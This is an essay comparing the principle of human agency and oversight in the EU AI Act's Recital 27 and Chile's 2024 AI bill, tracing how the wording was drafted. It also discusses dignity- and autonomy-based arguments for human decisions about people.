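# Human intervention and oversight as a principle of AI regulation: the EU, Chile and other national frameworks compared

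## The principle and the terms needed to read it

Human agency and oversight is a principle of AI regulation under which people keep the ability to make their own choices about AI and to control the systems they use. The European Union lists it first among seven ethical principles in Recital 27 of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The definition, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, comes from guidelines that an independent expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Under this definition, developers and users should treat AI as "a tool that serves people", respects "human dignity and personal autonomy" and can be "appropriately" controlled and overseen by humans. Chile's government put almost the same sentence into an AI bill in May 2024, and lawmakers in several other countries have adopted similar versions.

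The first part of the sentence concerns purpose, since a tool exists to benefit whoever it serves. Recital 6 of the same Act (*Recital 6*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives AI "the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". A system that saves a company paperwork but leaves the people it sorts worse off is hard to reconcile with that aim. The part on dignity and autonomy concerns treatment. Whoever runs the system should not treat a person as mere data or steer her choices without her knowledge. The last part concerns power. Somebody must be able to see what the system is doing and change it.

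A system can be fully under human control and still fail the rest of the principle, as when a company controls a system that it built to manipulate its customers. Much of the law on the subject still deals with control, probably because drafters find it easier to turn control into a technical requirement than dignity. The word "appropriately" leaves open how much control people need, who should hold it and when.

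### Agency, oversight, intervention and monitoring

Article 3 of the AI Act does not define human agency, human oversight or human intervention among its roughly seventy definitions, in the July 2026 version reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The Chilean bill, which the president sent to Congress with Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (2024), does not include them among its 25 definitions either. The bill calls the principle "intervención y supervisión humana" (human intervention and oversight), while the English text of the recital uses "agency" instead of "intervention". Laws often conflate these notions, leaving readers to distinguish them with little help.

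Slides by Chile's science minister, published by the business association ICARE (2024), list an AI system called "Laura" that manages waiting lists at a public hospital. Suppose another hospital uses AI to rank patients for treatment.

*Human agency* is people's ability to make their own informed choices when they use AI or when others use it on them. A patient has it if she knows that a system set her place in the queue, understands roughly what information it used, and can act on that knowledge, for example by sending in a newer scan or objecting. The surgeon needs agency too, and has little freedom in practice to disagree with the ranking if the hospital gives lower ratings to doctors who depart from it.

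*Human oversight* is the set of arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. In the hospital, these are staff training, a screen showing which factors raised or lowered a patient's place in the order, a way to override that order, and a manager with the authority to switch the system off. These arrangements have to exist before anything goes wrong, and staff may go months without using some of them.

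*Human intervention* is the act of changing, reviewing or halting a particular output or decision. For example, a surgeon notices that a system has ranked a patient fortieth on a waiting list because her record lacks last week's biopsy, and moves her to third.

*Monitoring* means watching how the system performs over time, without necessarily deciding anyone's case. For example, an analyst who compares the rankings every month may find that patients from one rural clinic wait longer than others with the same diagnosis, but the analyst doesn't change anyone's place on the list. The AI Act defines one form of monitoring, "post-market monitoring", in which the company that supplied the system collects and reviews experience from its use to identify any need for correction.

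Each of these can exist where another is missing. A hospital can monitor a system for years without giving any doctor the power to change a ranking. It can also let surgeons override the list freely but keep no record of it, so nobody learns that the same error recurs every week. Staff may have full control of a system that patients have never heard of, in which case oversight is strong but patients have hardly any agency. The European Commission summarises the Act by writing that "deployers ensure human oversight and monitoring", which could lead a hasty reader to conclude that a dashboard satisfies both.

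The Chilean president's message combines two tasks in its justification for human supervision of riskier systems. According to the message, supervisors can detect errors and changes in the environment where a system operates, and they can interpret its results in context and so reduce bias. An analyst with good statistics can do most of the detecting, but interpreting a result in context usually takes someone who looks at the individual patient.

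### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The 2019 guidelines name three modes in which humans can oversee a system.

With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. In the strict form, the hospital's ranking has no effect until a doctor has confirmed each patient's place. The expert group thought that having a human in the loop was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A spam filter, for example, would be useless if a person had to approve every message.

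With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The ranking takes effect each morning, and a coordinator monitors it and corrects what looks wrong. The guidelines define the term slightly differently from this everyday usage, as intervention during the system's design and monitoring once it is running, so the person on the loop may be an engineer who never sees a live case.

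A *human in command* decides whether and how to use the system. At the hospital, this is the board, which can limit the ranking to hip operations, exclude cancer patients from it, or stop using it. A human in command also considers the system's wider effects on society, which a doctor could not judge from one case.

The modes can be combined, and a board in command may well put a doctor in the loop for urgent cases and a coordinator on the loop for the rest. They also don't form a simple scale from weak to strict. A doctor who has to confirm three hundred places before nine o'clock is formally in the loop, but may exercise less judgement than a coordinator on the loop who has time to look into ten.

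### Provider, deployer and affected person

The AI Act assigns duties to people or organisations according to their role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A *deployer* uses a system under their own authority, except for private use. The Chilean bill calls these roles "proveedor" and "implementador". Both texts use *operator* to cover both roles, as well as importers, distributors and authorised representatives.

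In the hospital case, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The surgeon is neither, because she works under the hospital's authority. A hospital that commissions its own system and runs it under its own name is both under the EU definition. The division matters for oversight because only the provider can build an override into the software, and only the deployer can give a doctor the time and authority to use it.

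The *affected person* is the person about whom the system produces an output or decision, here the patient. EU legislators extended the Act to "affected persons" in the Union but did not define the term. On a natural reading, it covers everyone on the waiting list, including patients the ranking favoured. The Chilean definition is narrower, because a "persona afectada" is someone who is exposed to an AI system and suffers harm as a result. A patient who suspects a mistake but cannot yet show that it harmed her would seem to fall outside this definition.

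### Risk tiers

The EU's AI Act and the Chilean bill both vary the burden they put on a system according to its risk. The EU defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the Chilean drafters followed that definition closely. The Commission counts four levels of risk in the AI Act, while Article 5 of the Chilean bill explicitly sets out four classes. The OECD's *Bill Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the bill as a framework based on risk classification.

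| Tier | EU AI Act | Chilean bill of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Nine banned practices, among them social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images | Banned as incompatible with fundamental rights |
| High risk | Allowed under strict duties, human oversight among them; examples are CV-sorting and credit scoring | Allowed under a list of rules, human supervision among them |
| Limited risk | Duties of transparency, for instance for chatbots | Duty to make clear that people are dealing with a machine |
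| Minimal risk; in Chile "no evident risk" | No specific rules; spam filters and video games | Everything else, subject to the general principles |

The labels vary somewhat. The Commission now calls the third level "transparency risk", while the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* keeps "limited risks". The second row matters most for human oversight, because it is where both texts turn the general principle into specific requirements. In the EU, those requirements take effect in December 2027 for most sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

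A system can enter the EU's high-risk tier by two routes, which the European Commission restated in draft guidelines in 2026. The first covers regulated products, and safety components of them, that need an outside conformity assessment. The second covers uses listed in an annex to the Act. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the draft names emergency patient triage among the systems that may qualify. A tool that orders a waiting list for planned hip operations is harder to classify. The Chilean drafters set only a test, a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers' rights, and left the list to a later regulation by the science ministry. Significance depends on how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm is, and on whether it can affect one person or many.

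Chile may drop its risk tiers. In October 2026, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that the new government was preparing a more flexible text without risk categories. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) reports that the government's substitute amendment, which would replace the text of the pending bill, reached Congress on 4 December.

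### Recital, article, principle and rule

An EU law opens with *recitals*, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain what they are doing and why. Only the *articles* that follow create rights and duties. A court may use a recital to choose between two readings of an unclear article, but the EU's Court of Justice held in the Nilsson case in 1998 that a court cannot use a recital to depart from what an article provides.

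Recital 27 is weakly worded, even for a recital. It describes the seven principles as "non-binding" and leaves the Act's binding requirements unchanged. Under the recital, developers should build the principles into the design of AI models "when possible", while industry, universities, civil society and standards bodies are only encouraged to take them into account. The firmest wording makes the principles a basis for codes of conduct, which are also voluntary.

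A *principle* is less precise than a *rule*, wherever either appears in a law. A principle is a general standard that guides how people make and interpret rules, while a rule tells them what to do. Article 4 of the Chilean bill contains principles, the first of which is human intervention and oversight. All operators within the law's scope must observe them ("deberán observar"). Article 9 contains a rule, which an inspector can check with little interpretation: an operator whose high-risk system does not meet the requirements must immediately take steps to disable, withdraw or recall it.

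Many provisions fall between the two. The bill's specific requirement on human supervision is that technically trained people can supervise a high-risk system, "as appropriate" to the setting and in proportion to the risk. A regulator can check whether the supervisors are trained, but must judge whether the supervision is appropriate and proportionate. In the message, the president defends broad and simple standards because the technology changes quickly and sometimes unpredictably, with stricter rules developed from the principles where the risk is high.

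Guidance is advice that is not legally binding. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators around the world have relied on ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and that the EU stood out by choosing binding rules. Guidance can still have force in practice, because a company that ignores it takes a risk even if it breaks no law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities should follow them anyway.

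The same sentence has different legal effects depending on whether it is advice, an aid to interpretation or an enforceable duty. These differences would matter to the patient in fortieth place if she learned that nobody at the hospital could change a ranking. If the sentence is advice, the hospital can reply that it considered the principle and decided otherwise, and she has to find another law to rely on. If it is an aid to interpretation, she needs an article that already applies to the hospital, perhaps one that requires "appropriate" oversight, and her lawyer can cite the sentence to argue for a strict reading of that word. If it is an enforceable duty, she can complain that the hospital broke the principle itself. An authority then has to decide what "appropriately controlled" means for this kind of waiting list. The hospital had to guess the answer when it bought the system, and it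 is in breach if it guessed wrong.

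## How the wording passed from EU guidelines into a recital and a Chilean bill

The High-Level Expert Group on AI included the principle of human agency and oversight in the EU guidelines it wrote and presented in April 2019. The exact sentence that now defines the principle appears to date from June 2023, when the European Parliament put it into a proposed article of the AI Act. EU negotiators then moved the sentence to a recital, and in May 2024 Chile's government put it into an article of its AI bill.

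### The 2019 guidelines

The expert group issued a first draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final version, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group assumed that existing law would cover lawfulness and gave advice only on ethics and robustness.

Pratesi and Straccia, in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, summarise how the group developed that advice. It started from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system is for and why it produced a result). From these it derived seven requirements for developers and deployers. The first is human agency and oversight. The others are technical robustness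 and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. A checklist at the end helps companies test their own systems.

In the guidelines, oversight follows from autonomy. People who deal with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination", so nobody should build systems that coerce, deceive, manipulate or herd them. Designers should leave room for human choice, which requires humans to oversee the system's work. The expert group placed human dignity under a separate heading, the prevention of harm, but the later sentence joins these ideas.

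EU legislators correctly credited the guidelines with the substance of the definition, but the expert group had worded the requirement differently, as AI that supports human autonomy and decision-making. The description of AI as a tool is closer to the memorandum accompanying the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which calls AI "a tool for people". The legislators also renamed the group's requirements "principles" in the recital, although the group had reserved that word for the four more abstract ideas.

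### Parliament's Article 4a

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no article on general principles. Its Article 4 dealt with updating a technical annex. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted for amendments that included deleting that article and inserting a new Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems". Parliament recorded 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The vote set Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states' governments but did not yet make law.

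Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, all operators "shall make their best efforts" to develop and use AI systems in line with six principles. The same applies to foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. The first principle is human agency and oversight, defined in the sentence this section traces. The six principles leave out accountability, the seventh item in the 2019 guidelines.

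Parliament added a second paragraph that narrowed the apparent effect of the first. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would comply with the principles by meeting the Act's specific requirements. For all AI systems, companies could apply the principles through existing provisions, technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". A third paragraph would require the Commission and a planned AI Office to include the principles in their requests for technical standards and in their guidance for companies.

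### What the negotiators kept

The final Act contains no such article. The negotiators kept the definitions but moved them to Recital 27, which describes the principles as "non-binding". In the English text, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, the sentence on oversight differs from Parliament's only in its verb. AI systems "are developed and used" as a tool, where Parliament had written "shall be developed and used".

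The recital lists all seven principles but defines only the six that Parliament had defined, without explaining accountability. This is good evidence that the definitions reached the recital through Article 4a and not directly from the guidelines. The negotiators replaced Parliament's instruction to the Commission and the AI Office with milder lines on voluntary codes and standards.

### Three versions side by side

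The two EU versions are so close in English that the comparison with Chile has to use the Spanish texts, where translators made different choices. The table compares Article 4a in the Spanish version (European Parliament, 2023), Recital 27 as published in July 2024 (European Union, 2024), and Article 4(a) of the bill that Chile's Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia sent to Congress on 7 May 2024.

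| Phrase in English | Parliament, June 2023 | Recital 27, July 2024 | Chile, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| human agency and oversight | Intervención y vigilancia humanas | acción y supervisión humanas | Intervención y supervisión humana |
| shall be / are developed and used | se desarrollarán y utilizarán | se desarrollan y utilizan | se desarrollarán y utilizarán |
| as a tool that serves people | como una herramienta al servicio de las personas | como herramienta al servicio de las personas | como una herramienta al servicio del ser humano |
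| respects human dignity and personal autonomy | que respete la dignidad humana y la autonomía personal | que respeta la dignidad humana y la autonomía personal | que respete la dignidad humana y la autonomía personal |
| functioning in a way that can be | que funcione de manera que pueda ser | que funciona de manera que pueda ser | que funcione de manera que pueda ser |
| appropriately controlled and overseen | controlada y vigilada adecuadamente | controlada y vigilada adecuadamente | controlada y vigilada adecuadamente |

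The verbs in Chile's bill match those in Parliament's text throughout. This is limited evidence that the bill drew on that text, because anyone turning a description into a legal provision would change "are developed" to "shall be developed", and in Spanish the later verbs tend to change with it. The last row fits either source. The bill's label combines Parliament's "intervención" for agency with the recital's "supervisión" for oversight.

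"Al servicio del ser humano" (at the service of the human being) is Chile's own wording, and the drafters also used it in Article 1, on the purpose of the law. The president's explanatory message uses "al servicio de las personas" (at the service of people), as do both EU texts. Chileans also had reason to know this phrase from their Constitution, where a 2021 amendment applies it to scientific and technological development.

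The message and the article also differ on the last verb. The message requires that a system can be "controlada y supervisada" by humans, while the article has "controlada y vigilada". A company would have only a weak argument that the article demands less than the president promised because "vigilar" can mean merely to watch. "Controlada" already covers the power to change what a system does, and Spanish speakers use both verbs for the same EU concept. The EU recital has "supervisión" in the label and "vigilada" in the definition, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, calls the Act's article on human oversight "vigilancia humana".

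### Did Chile follow Parliament's draft?

Several terms in the rest of Chile's Article 4 match the Spanish version of Parliament's text but not that of the final Act. These terms are better evidence of where the wording came from than the sentence itself.

| English term | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| deployer | implementador | responsable del despliegue | implementador |
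| technical robustness and safety | solidez y seguridad técnicas | solidez técnica y seguridad | solidez y seguridad técnica |
| privacy and data governance | privacidad y gobernanza de datos | gestión de la privacidad y de los datos | privacidad y gobernanza de datos |
| social and environmental well-being | bienestar social y medioambiental | bienestar social y ambiental | bienestar social y medioambiental |

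The EU published the final Spanish text two months after the Chilean bill, so the bill's drafters could not have copied from it. They could have used the version that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 13 March, eight weeks before the bill, but that version already translated "deployer" as "responsable del despliegue". The bill's use of "implementador" therefore suggests that they worked from the older text.

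The structure is even harder to explain any other way. Parliament's article opens by addressing "todos los operadores que entren en el ámbito de aplicación" (all operators within the scope) of the regulation, and Chile's opens with the same words about its own law. Recital 27 could not have been the model for this opening, because a recital has no operators to address.

The closing paragraphs also match. Parliament wanted the Commission and the AI Office to incorporate the principles into guidance "destinadas a prestar asistencia" (intended to assist) providers and deployers "en cuanto al modo de desarrollar y utilizar" (on how to develop and use) AI systems. The Chilean bill requires the science ministry and the data protection agency to do the same, and it repeats both Spanish phrases. The Chilean drafters left out Parliament's reference to technical standards. They added that the two bodies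 must apply the principles when they regulate and inspect, which Parliament had not asked of the Commission.

Wording from older EU drafts also appears elsewhere in the Chilean papers. In the message, the president writes that AI needs "nuevas formas de vigilancia regulatoria" (new forms of regulatory oversight) and a safe space for experimentation. This is the Commission's 2021 wording, from which Parliament cut "new forms of". Parliament printed the Commission's text and its own amendments in parallel columns, so the Chilean drafters may have had both in one document.

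Before it reached the bill, Parliament's Spanish sentence appeared word for word, including "al servicio de las personas", in Chile's updated national AI policy, approved by a decree dated 11 April 2024. Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025) has it under the heading "IA Centrada en las personas" (people-centred AI). The policy and the bill also share some phrases that Parliament never used, for example that AI systems will process only data that comply with the rules on quality and integrity. One of the two Chilean texts must have drawn on the other, or both on a common draft. But the policy lacks the clause on operators, the closing instruction to officials and the label "intervención", so Article 4 must also have drawn on Parliament's text or a paper based on it.

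The drafters did not explain the wording in the message. The president writes that the bill's principles reflect international consensus, and he describes the EU Act as adopted "en marzo recién pasado" (this past March), without mentioning Article 4a. He therefore knew that a final text existed. The textual evidence doesn't show that Chile deliberately chose the stronger version over the weaker one, because a team that began drafting in 2023 and never updated its model text would have produced the same article.

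The Chileans' changes to Parliament's text look more deliberate. They replaced "best efforts" with "deberán observar" (must observe), which is a firmer duty on its face. They also left out Parliament's second paragraph, which included the assurance that the principles create no new obligations. They restored accountability as the seventh principle and added an eighth, on consumer rights, which has no counterpart in the EU lists and covers fair treatment, truthful and timely information, freedom of choice and safety.

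### The earlier Chilean motion

Tomás Lagomarsino and other Chilean deputies had already proposed an AI law in 2023, Boletín 15869-19, which Congress later merged with the government's bill. Lagomarsino's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2023) is also based on EU law, but on an earlier stage of it. The motion states that the European Parliament adopted the AI Act in 2021, when the Commission had only proposed it. The latest event it mentions is from April 2023, two months before Parliament voted for Article 4a. The timing probably explains why the motion has no general list of principles.

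The Chilean bill regulates AI mainly through permits. Anyone who wants to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile must first apply to a new National AI Commission, which has 60 days to respond. A permit lasts five years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new one. The bill does not exempt low-risk systems, so read literally, it would require a small business to apply before using an AI spam filter.

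The motion includes a principle of human oversight ("principio de vigilancia humana"), but only for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, rate credit or set priorities for ambulances. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, through a suitable interface and a dedicated button to start, interrupt and shut it down. The supplier's instructions must explain how to carry out this oversight. A breach of the law carries a fine of 200 monthly tax units, a unit Chile uses for many fines, and anyone who develops or uses a system of unacceptable risk faces prison.

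The deputies thought of oversight as equipment that an official could check before issuing a permit. A year later, the government's bill made it a standard for every operator within the law's scope and dropped both the general permit and the button.

### What came from UNESCO and the OECD

The message also cites UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies that includes Chile. Chile took different things from each.

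Chile took a procedure from UNESCO, a readiness assessment designed to help governments apply the organisation's Recommendation. By the president's account, Chile was the first country to carry it out. More than 300 people took part in 2023. The results led to an updated national AI policy and to the view that Chile needed legislation. A public consultation on the policy's governance and ethics chapter followed in early 2024, with 640 participants.

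Chile took the definition of an AI system, which sets the scope of the bill, from the OECD. It had adhered to the OECD's AI principles in 2019, the year the EU guidelines were published. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the two sets and found no major difference, except that the EU's was clearer and more detailed. The "international consensus" in the message is therefore plausible as a description of the ideas.

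This doesn't make UNESCO or the OECD the source of the sentence. UNESCO's text on oversight is about responsibility. Under it, people may choose to rely on AI, but AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". UNESCO also expects oversight by the public as well as by individuals. The OECD's 2019 principles mention a "capacity for human determination" as one example of the safeguards that AI developers and operators should put in place. On 3 May 2024, four days before the Chilean bill, OECD governments changed that phrase to "capacity for human agency and oversight".

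## What "tool", "human dignity" and "personal autonomy" require

The sentence went through several drafts in Brussels and Santiago, but none of the drafters defined "tool", "human dignity" or "personal autonomy". Anyone applying the sentence has to look for the meaning of these terms in constitutional law and moral philosophy, where arguments about them are much older than AI.

### Human dignity

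Dignity in this sense is the worth every person has simply by being a person, so nobody can earn it or forfeit it by being poor, foolish or guilty. Immanuel Kant drew its best-known consequence in 1785, when he wrote that people must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". A housing office that counts its applicants to justify next year's budget uses them as a means, but not only as a means, and wrongs nobody. It would treat them only as a means if it tried out an unproven fraud detector on them because people on benefits rarely sue.

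In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on dignity to strike down a provision that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts that the judges objected to state action that treats people as objects and deprives them of their rights. Shooting down the plane might well have saved more lives than it took. For that court, dignity limits what the state may do to a person even for a good result, so it can matter even when an automated decision is entirely correct.

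Article 1 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The official explanations treat dignity both as a right and as the basis of the other rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so its effect on a private landlord who sorts tenants with AI will come mostly through other legislation. Chile's Constitution opens with the statement that people are born free and equal in dignity and rights.

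The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires each state that joins to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of AI systems. The explanatory report says that uses of AI should not dehumanise people, weaken their agency or reduce them to data points, and that developers should not make machines seem human in ways that interfere with dignity. It also says that autonomy includes people's control over the use and effects of AI in their own lives.

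Article 7 of the convention is firmer than Recital 27 because it binds states, though each state may choose measures that suit its legal system. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, while each state decides how to address the risks from other companies. Someone who lost her housing benefit because of a software decision would usually need a national law that gives effect to Article 7 before she could rely on it in court.

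### Whose autonomy?

The legal philosopher Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes rational autonomy as the capacity to step back from one's desires, habits and peers, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on one's own judgement. He considers it a vital part of human dignity. Dignity and autonomy are distinct, since a patient in a coma has full dignity but cannot exercise autonomy. One of his examples is a device that disables a car when its owner misses a payment. An ordinary debtor can decide whether to pay and take the consequences, but this driver has lost that choice.

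Up to three parties to the same decision may claim autonomy. The operator, meaning the provider or deployer, wants freedom to organise its work. The user, who works with the output, wants to exercise judgement. The affected person wants to run her own life and have some say in decisions about it. One person can be both user and affected person, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot about her own eviction.

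Users have an interest in exercising their own judgement. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whom Tasioulas quotes, wrote that officials who lose their discretion may feel "like cogs in a machine". The number of US state bills that require a human in the loop has surged. A Social Science Research Council essay on these bills says it is unresolved how much pressure workers face to accept an algorithm's recommendation and whether they have the right to reject it.

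But more autonomy for the user can mean less for the person affected. Huq's example comes from US federal courts, where judges set sentences using guidelines he calls a very elementary algorithm. A judge looks up the offence and the defendant's criminal history to find a sentencing range. The range was binding until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, and one study found that a defendant could receive six months more depending on the judge. Some studies also found wider racial sentencing gaps between otherwise similar defendants.

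The judges had gained autonomy. Defendants could now have a judge consider arguments that the guidelines left out, but their sentences became less predictable and depended more on luck. Huq admits that a disparity is not in itself a flaw, since whether it is one depends on why a society punishes. Tasioulas argues that departures from a rule are not arbitrary if there are good reasons for them and judges reliably follow those reasons. The racial gaps are hard to defend in that way. Giving officials more discretion therefore does not by itself promote the "personal autonomy" of the people they decide about. An organisation has no personal autonomy on any ordinary reading, so an operator that wants more discretion needs a different justification.

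### The argument for a human decision

Dignity and autonomy are both grounds for arguing that some decisions need a human being, even if a machine would decide equally well. Europeans wrote a version of this argument into law long before the AI Act. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces how European data protection law came to include such a right to protect dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because computers seemed fair and objective.

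Some of Huq's examples show that Americans have also insisted on human decisions, which complicates the objection, prompted by this history, that the argument only generalises a European habit. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that a judge may not treat an algorithm's risk score as the determining factor when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes because residents pressed for human decisions, and the city then found far fewer defective pipes. The tool assessed pipes rather than people, so the residents were presumably not defending their dignity and perhaps wanted a say in what happened on their own street.

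The argument has three premises:

1. Whoever holds power over people owes them treatment as beings who can give and ask for reasons.
2. A decision that no human considers fails to treat them in this way.
3. Human oversight supplies what is missing.

Two invented cases help test the premises. In both, a city refuses housing benefit to anyone with savings above 16,000 euros, and an applicant has 19,000, so refusing her is correct. In the first case, software reads her bank data and sends her a refusal within seconds, and no official sees it. In the second, the software puts the same refusal in a queue, and a clerk approves two hundred refusals, including hers, without opening any of the files.

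Real examples of harmful automated decisions usually involve mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until a conscientious official looked into it. Her case is a strong argument for accuracy, but a better database would have helped her just as much as the official did. An argument based on dignity has to apply even to applicants who were correctly refused.

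### Owing people reasons

In the *Laws*, Plato describes two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries on to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, explains the illness, learns from the patient and prescribes nothing without consent. Tasioulas likens the first doctor to a machine-learning system trained on a vast store of data. Both doctors may cure, but only the second treats the patient as someone who can understand and agree. He argues that giving reasons for a legal decision similarly lets a person check it against the law and challenge it, and gives her some assurance that someone considered her arguments.

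Huq objects that states routinely act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court declines most appeals without explanation, and legislatures pass statutes that change people's lives without justifying them to each person affected. A general duty to give reasons would, in his words, "choke the modern state".

Defenders reply by narrowing the claim. *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas, 2024) proposes a right to a human decision only where a decision significantly affects someone's rights, duties or basic interests. Its examples include hiring, criminal sentences, priority for medical treatment and eligibility for welfare benefits. The housing refusal falls well within this class.

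Huq also answers the narrower claim, arguing that people do give reasons for automated decisions, but earlier, when they choose the system's goal, data and features. This is plainly true of the savings limit, which the city's council debated and a programmer put into the software. The objection does not refute the first premise, but it no longer follows that the software violates it.

### Decisions that no human considers

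Tasioulas identifies four ways in which explanations of automated decisions can fall short. There may be no explanation available, because the developers keep it secret or cannot understand their own system. The explanation may be too technical for the person concerned. It may show how the system reached its output without justifying that output, as with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Or the system may produce a respectable justification afterwards that played no part in the result.

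The letter in the first case passes on all four counts. "You have 19,000 euros and the limit is 16,000" is easy to understand, justifies the refusal, and is its actual cause. The result would be different if the city had used a model trained on old files that refused her because people with her postcode and spending habits usually turn out to be ineligible. The refusal would still be correct because she is over the limit, but that fact would have played no part in the decision.

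The applicant may also want to give her own reasons. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Suppose 5,000 euros of her savings are compensation for an injury and she needs the money for a wheelchair ramp. A person who reads this can see why it might matter, even if no earlier applicant mentioned a ramp.

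Huq doubts that this distinguishes people from machines, because designers can give a machine evidence about the individual and officials constantly generalise. Current language models strengthen his point, since they can read the applicant's letter and discuss the ramp sensibly. He also notes that many benefit rules fix in advance which facts count. If the city's rule has no exception for compensation, a human hearing would show the applicant courtesy but would not change the decision. Binns's argument therefore applies only where the law leaves room for judgement, such as through a hardship clause.

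Huq does see a difference where the state assigns blame. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walks past and sees it. If the screen was another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake would suggest a problem with her eyesight, because only her belief depended on the screen's actual colour. A finding that the applicant had hidden money, made because people like her often do, would resemble the owner's belief. Huq thinks this difference matters for deterrence, which is the state's interest and not the individual's. That seems to overlook the interest that anyone accused of fraud has in being judged on what she did.

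When the explanation is good and the rule leaves no discretion, the only remaining complaint is that nobody answers for the refusal. A human judge can commit to the law and stand behind a decision, but Tasioulas holds that present AI systems cannot make commitments. People seem to value this accountability separately from the result. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew the human might make more errors, although she would choose the algorithm herself.

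Tasioulas accepts that the people who designed and bought the system are answerable, but regards this as a different kind of responsibility. They answer for the system, to everyone it affects, and often could not have predicted what it would do in a particular case. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) goes further, arguing that where someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty, a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree with it, because no moral agent has taken the decision on as their own.

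Critics argue that dignity can also count against this conclusion. Huq writes that appearing before an official who quickly ranks you can be humiliating, and that the official may simply dislike you. Some people find an automated therapist easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and welfare applicants, who face heavy stigma, might feel the same about a screen. He suspects that the wish to deal with a human may be a matter of taste that the next generation will not share. Sparks and Jayaram (2021) see a gain in freedom and equality under what they call "rule by automation", because no official has discretionary power over the citizen.

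Tasioulas would answer that people who judge badly are still capable of judging well, so a litigant can reasonably hope for understanding from a human judge but not from a machine. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also reject the argument that human flaws justify leaving decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Ober and Tasioulas argue that even a conscious, autonomous AI would lack solidarity with the person it was judging. A merciful sentence from a human who could have been in the defendant's position has a meaning that the same sentence from a machine would lack.

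These replies are strong for a prison sentence or a hardship claim, but weak for the comparison of 19,000 with 16,000. An official who made that comparison by hand would exercise no judgement that the applicant could want justified. If the applicant prefers not to explain her poverty to a stranger, respect for her autonomy favours using the software. The second premise therefore holds for decisions that require judgement about a person, but much less for arithmetic.

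### The clerk who never reads the file

In the second case a human is in the loop, but the applicant is, if anything, worse off. The clerk has considered nothing, so he cannot say he weighed her circumstances, yet his name on the letter suggests to her that somebody did. The third premise fails completely in this case, whether or not such clerks are common.

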